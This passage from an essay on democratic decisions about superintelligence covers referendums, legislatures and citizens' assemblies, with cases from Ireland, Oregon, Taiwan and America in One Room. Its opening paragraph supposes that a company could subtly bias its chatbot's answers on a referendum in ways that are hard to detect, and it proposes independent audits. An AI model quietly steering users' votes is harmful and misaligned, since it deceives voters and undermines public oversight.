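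The estimate assumes that a campaign has to seek out voters. In a referendum on superintelligence, many voters would ask a chatbot how to vote, and the company that made it could have billions of dollars at stake in the answer. A small bias would cost the company almost nothing, and outsiders would struggle to detect it because each conversation is private. An independent audit of how the leading chatbots answer questions about the referendum would therefore be more useful than watermarks, since these voters would already know that an AI wrote the answers.

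### Legislatures are targets too

None of this proves that legislators would decide with less interference. A petition to a legislator is as easy to automate as a petition for a ballot. For *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails on policy to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model much weaker than today's, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the students' emails more often, but the difference was less than two percentage points.

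Faked constituent mail predates AI. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that a campaign funded by broadband companies had sent Congress more than half a million letters in the names of people who had never agreed to them. A delegate who decides her vote on superintelligence by counting her mail could be responding to letters generated by a company's software rather than to her constituents' views.

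A company also has fewer people to persuade in a legislature. If 150 million Americans rejected superintelligence by 51% to 49%, a company would have to change 1.5 million votes to reverse the result, at a cost of about $111 million by the estimate above. If the Senate rejected it by 51 to 49, the company would have to change two votes. It could offer the two senators campaign money, which it could not offer to 1.5 million voters, and send its best people to talk to them for months.

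Senators, however, have staff who can phone a sample of the people whose names are on the letters they receive. Senators can also question a company's executives under oath, with its critics in the room. A voter who hears an argument from a chatbot at home cannot tell whether it told her neighbor the opposite.

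## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Legislators can study superintelligence for months but depend on parties and donors, while few voters in a referendum would study it for long. Some democratic theorists propose a third option, which is to put the question to a random sample of citizens, large enough to resemble the public but small enough that its members can study the evidence closely.

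James Fishkin, a Stanford political scientist, invented the deliberative poll. *What I Learned from Listening to Americans Deliberate* (The American Interest, 2019) explains his view that the poll's sample can show what the whole public would conclude if everyone could meet and weigh the arguments under good conditions. Citizens' assemblies rest on the same idea. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*.

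### How the method works

Organizers start with a lottery to recruit participants. In 2024, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements made with AI. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, recalled in a talk archived by SayIt that 447 people then deliberated at tables of ten.

Most people ignore these invitations, so organizers usually add a second step called stratified selection. They divide the volunteers by age, sex, region and education, and draw from each group until the panel matches the census. This cannot correct for traits they didn't measure. People who give up a weekend to discuss superintelligence may be unusually excited or frightened by it, so organizers should also ask volunteers for their opinion of it beforehand and select a panel whose opinions match the public's.

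The members read a briefing with arguments on each side and discuss it in small groups with a moderator. Each group chooses questions to ask experts who disagree. In a deliberative poll, members fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after deliberating, and they don't have to reach agreement. Members of a citizens' assembly usually meet over several weekends, write recommendations and vote on them.

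An online experiment randomly assigned people to discuss an issue together, think it over alone or only receive information. Discussion brought more benefits than solitary thought, which suggests that a legislature could not replace an assembly by mailing people the briefing.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. PolicyEd reports that another 844 people stayed home as a control group. *America in One Room*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the briefing booklet, which gave competing arguments about proposals on the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy.

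The control group matters because opinions can change for reasons unconnected with the event. Suppose support for lifting a ban on superintelligence rises from 30% to 45% among people who deliberate, and from 30% to 34% among those who stay at home and watch the news. Deliberation then accounts for

(45 − 30) − (34 − 30) = 11 points.

In 2019, subtracting the control group's change made little difference. Fishkin told Salon that the group "didn't change appreciably at all on the issues" (*Civil discourse over "civil war"*, 2019). Among the participants in Dallas, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, found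 that the parties moved closer together on policy and disliked each other less.

Such large changes in one weekend make it hard to treat an ordinary poll as a fixed instruction, though they don't show that the later opinions were wiser. The most striking results also concerned proposals that divided the parties sharply, and superintelligence does not. Deliberators might change their opinions on it a lot because few held firm ones to begin with, or hardly at all because there was no partisan disagreement to reduce.

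Some effects lasted. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed both groups again about a year later and found that the groups differed in how they intended to vote and in how they voted. It attributes these differences to greater political engagement.

### Ireland's abortion amendment

Nothing followed from the weekend in Dallas except a report. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendations went to Parliament and then to the voters.

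Since 1983 the Irish constitution had given a fetus a right to life equal to its mother's, and governments had avoided the subject for years. In 2016 Parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. They spent five weekends on abortion, hearing from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides. In April 2017, 87% voted against keeping the constitutional provision as it was, and 64% voted to make abortion available for any reason, most of them favoring a time limit.

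A committee of both houses accepted only some of these recommendations. It supported abortion on request up to 12 weeks but rejected the assembly's proposal to allow it later on social and economic grounds. Micheál Martin, the leader of the opposition party Fianna Fáil, announced in January 2018 that he had changed his mind and would support repeal, although a conference of his party had voted against it. The Dáil, the lower house, approved the referendum bill in March by 110 votes to 32. On 25 May, 66.4% of voters voted for repeal, on a turnout of 64%.

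The sequence resembles double consent with an extra step at the start, because the Irish constitution can change only if both Parliament and the voters approve. The assembly's 64% was close to the voters' 66%, but this is weak evidence that the assembly persuaded the country, because the two votes were on different questions and about three in four voters told an exit poll that they had always known how they would vote. The assembly probably had more effect on politicians, who learned that ordinary people could discuss abortion calmly and would go further than most politicians had dared to.

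A later Irish assembly recommended changes to what the constitution says about families, women and care. In March 2024 the government put two amendments to a referendum, using its own, weaker wording on care. Voters rejected both, with 68% and 74% voting no. An assembly's support therefore doesn't guarantee the public's, particularly when politicians rewrite the proposal before the vote.

### Oregon's panels

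Oregon has used randomly selected panels to inform voters directly. For its Citizens' Initiative Review, about 20 voters spent several days questioning supporters and opponents of a ballot measure, then wrote a one-page statement. The state printed the statement in the pamphlet it mails to every household before an election.

In 2010 the first panel voted 21 to 3 against Measure 73, which set long minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. Voters still passed it, with 57% of the vote. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues ran a survey experiment during the campaign. About two-thirds of people who had not seen the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who had read it. If the statement lowered support by 25 points among its readers, another 28% of the electorate would have had to read it for the measure to fail. Fewer than half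 of voters had heard of the panel.

Four years later, a panel voted 11 to 9 against requiring labels on genetically modified food, and the measure failed by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. The statement could easily have decided that result, and so could chance, because the panel would have tied if one panelist had changed sides. The table gives the chance that a truly random panel of each size would produce a majority for a proposal that 55% of the public would favor once informed.

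| Members | Similar in size to | Chance of a majority in favor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | An Oregon panel | 59% |
| 99 | Ireland's assembly | 84% |
| 523 | America in One Room | 99% |

A panel of 20 is too small to decide a question that close, but its written reasons can still help voters, who are free to disagree with its count.

### An assembly on the pace of AI

In a September 2026 essay, Hélène Landemore and Tang call for a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to help set the pace of advanced AI development. They had already recommended random selection as a way to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with Andrew Sorota.

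The essay came out eleven days after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and promised independent evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang doubt these promises are enough, because the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. Rival companies have little reason to trust that arrangement, and rival governments have even less reason to.

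The race to build superintelligence has been compared to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that the others will leave first.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, slowing down alone is worth 0, and racing is worth 3 whatever the other country does. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* should slow down too if 4*q* > 3, that is, if *q* is above 75%. Raising each side's confidence from 60% to 80% would therefore lead both to slow down without forcing either. Landemore and Tang think this requires a way to verify what the companies are doing and a witness that every side finds credible. The evaluators could do the verification, and an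 assembly that belonged to no company or government could be the witness.

The argument fails if a government wants to win more than it wants a shared slowdown. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and no witness can change that. Donald Trump has talked as if he has this preference. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he rejected a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI, wins".

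An assembly's makeup might also reassure one rival more than another. If it had 1,000 members chosen in proportion to world population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. American officials might not regard that as neutral, and either government could pressure members who had to go home afterward.

In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport that range from bicycles to rockets. Superintelligence would presumably be among the rockets. Tang argued that translation and other uses that people know to be safe should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for systems nobody understands should go to those uses instead.

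The hardest problem is how a global assembly could bind anyone. A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a three-stage plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots, and people would then deliberate with one another online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier results. She admitted that the companies' models have their own values, which are often more extreme than those of the people consulted.

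The assembly would produce a constitution for AI that no court could enforce. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would bind governments because ignoring it would damage their reputations. Landemore adds that countries might lose access to joint safety research or to chips. But only other governments and companies could impose that penalty. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol, which set a date for ending the use of ozone-damaging chemicals. Governments negotiated that treaty and wrote it into their own laws. They would have to do the same for an assembly's decision on superintelligence, so legislators would still have to decide whether to follow it.

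### Deliberations on AI so far

Randomly selected citizens have discussed AI several times, mostly on questions narrower than superintelligence. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 60 people met in Brussels for three weekends to recommend how Europe should use and regulate AI. A Taiwanese assembly that year proposed making platforms liable for losses from fake advertisements. About 85% of its members supported the package, and Taiwan's legislature passed a law with votes from several parties.

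Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on larger forums. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Landemore reports that two later forums, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries, considered how AI chatbots should handle cultural differences and personal data, and how open they should be with users. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans, but the participants mostly voted on one another's statements online.

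More recent projects include the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes both as ways to turn public views into policy. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published its plans in July 2026, aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international talks on AI.

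None of these deliberations appears to have covered whether anyone should build superintelligence. Belgium's panel and the Stanford forums assumed that AI would continue to develop and discussed how it should behave or who should regulate it. They are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but a legislator can't infer from them what the participants would have said about a ban.

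An assembly on superintelligence would also need a suitable question. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to handling emergencies. This fits Thomas Christiano's division between ends and means. Members could hear rival estimates of the chance of disaster without settling which was right, then vote on the highest chance they would accept: one in a hundred, one in ten thousand or none at all. If 70% of them would accept no more than one in ten thousand and a legislature's best estimate was one in a thousand, legislators who considered that safe enough would know that this was their own opinion and not the public's.

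### What it could tell a legislator

Frazier (2026) remarks in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge a policy. A deliberative poll gives a delegate something closer to a considered instruction. It also tests the common excuse that constituents would agree with her if they knew what she knew.

But the sample is national, and she represents one district. America in One Room had about one participant for every House seat. She could estimate informed local opinion by applying the national change to a local poll. If 60% of her district opposes lifting a ban, and opposition fell by 12 points more among the national participants than in the control group, then perhaps 48% of her constituents would oppose it once informed. This assumes her district would react like the rest of the country.

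She would then have two instructions. Of the people who can vote against her next year, 60% are still opposed, and the 48% is only an estimate. A delegate who follows the estimate is relying on a judgment about what her constituents should think, which is close to what a trustee does. It would be safer to publish the assembly's reasons and poll the district again before she votes.

For a trustee, the assembly's reasons matter more than its vote. Hanna Pitkin would require her to explain an unpopular vote, and an assembly could judge the explanation before she cast it instead of at the next election. A legislator who wants to authorize a system could put her case to a hundred citizens who had also heard her critics. If she couldn't persuade many of them, she would have reason to doubt her case or her understanding of what people fear.

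In a smaller American version, reported in 2015 by William Minozzi, Michael Neblo and colleagues, members of Congress held online town halls on immigration or the detention of terrorism suspects with constituents whom the researchers had recruited. Participants moved toward their representative's position and became more likely to vote for that representative. This is encouraging for trustees who explain themselves, but the member was the main speaker, so the sessions tested the member's ability to persuade more than the quality of the member's reasons. An assembly on superintelligence should give the member's opponents equal speaking time.

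### Members, organizers and everyone else

Nobody elects the members of an assembly or can remove them. In Denizen's *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz*, Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, considers this an advantage because members don't have to think about re-election or raise campaign money. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, they are judges rather than politicians, and have no electoral reason to pander. But they also have no reputation to protect and no reason to worry about what happens after they go home, so a company with billions of dollars at stake might find a hundred temporary members easier to bribe than a chamber of legislators under constant scrutiny.

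One answer is to make the assembly advisory, so that legislators still answer for the decision. France did this in 2019, when a convention of 150 citizens began work on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but then rejected some. Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* says the convention made 149 proposals and that more than 60% of them became policy. The members were less satisfied, and in early 2021 they rated the government's uptake of their ideas 3.3 out of 10. If legislators can choose which recommendations to follow, they can cite the assembly when it agrees with them and ignore it when it doesn't. That would be harder if the law required a recorded vote on each recommendation.

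Randomly selected citizens can also hold binding power. Michigan's voters gave such citizens the power to draw electoral districts, and Equality by Lot's *Bagenstos on sortition in the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission* describes the three rounds of random draws that help choose the commissioners. But a bad electoral map lasts ten years at most. With superintelligence, a binding assembly would be safer if it could only refuse permission, because a later assembly could reverse a refusal but might not be able to reverse an approval.

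Whoever runs an assembly can influence its result through the briefing and the choice of experts. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans to choose constitutions for AI models. Members would first train for three months with materials from experts in government and industry, the same people whose judgment on superintelligence the council is supposed to check. Even a well-run process can go wrong in small ways. In early 2018, after Ireland's assembly had finished its work on abortion, a recruiter broke the rules by finding seven replacement members through personal contacts, and the organizers had to remove them.

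Organizers can reduce the risk of a biased briefing by letting campaigners on each side approve it and by publishing it. Members can also request speakers. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* suggests that a government unwilling to invite researchers worried about AI safety would find it harder to refuse one the members had requested. Running two assemblies on superintelligence with different organizers would be a stronger test. If both reached the same answer, the briefing probably didn't produce it.

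People who did not take part in an assembly may remain unpersuaded, as Irish voters did in 2024. They never heard the experts, and Cristina Lafont would say that asking them to trust the assembly is asking for blind deference again. Tang accepts part of this, observing in remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave out most of the world, and that everyone else needs other ways to take part. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further, arguing that researchers should pay less attention to temporary panels and more to the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

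AI tools could let tens of thousands of people deliberate in small groups at once, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests, but in a country of 50 million voters, 50,000 participants are still only one in a thousand. Most people would learn of the assembly's conclusions from the news, a politician or a chatbot. The Oregon experiment suggests that a single page written by fellow voters can change many readers' minds. For a similar page on superintelligence to do so, voters would have to read it and believe that nobody with a stake in the technology had written it.
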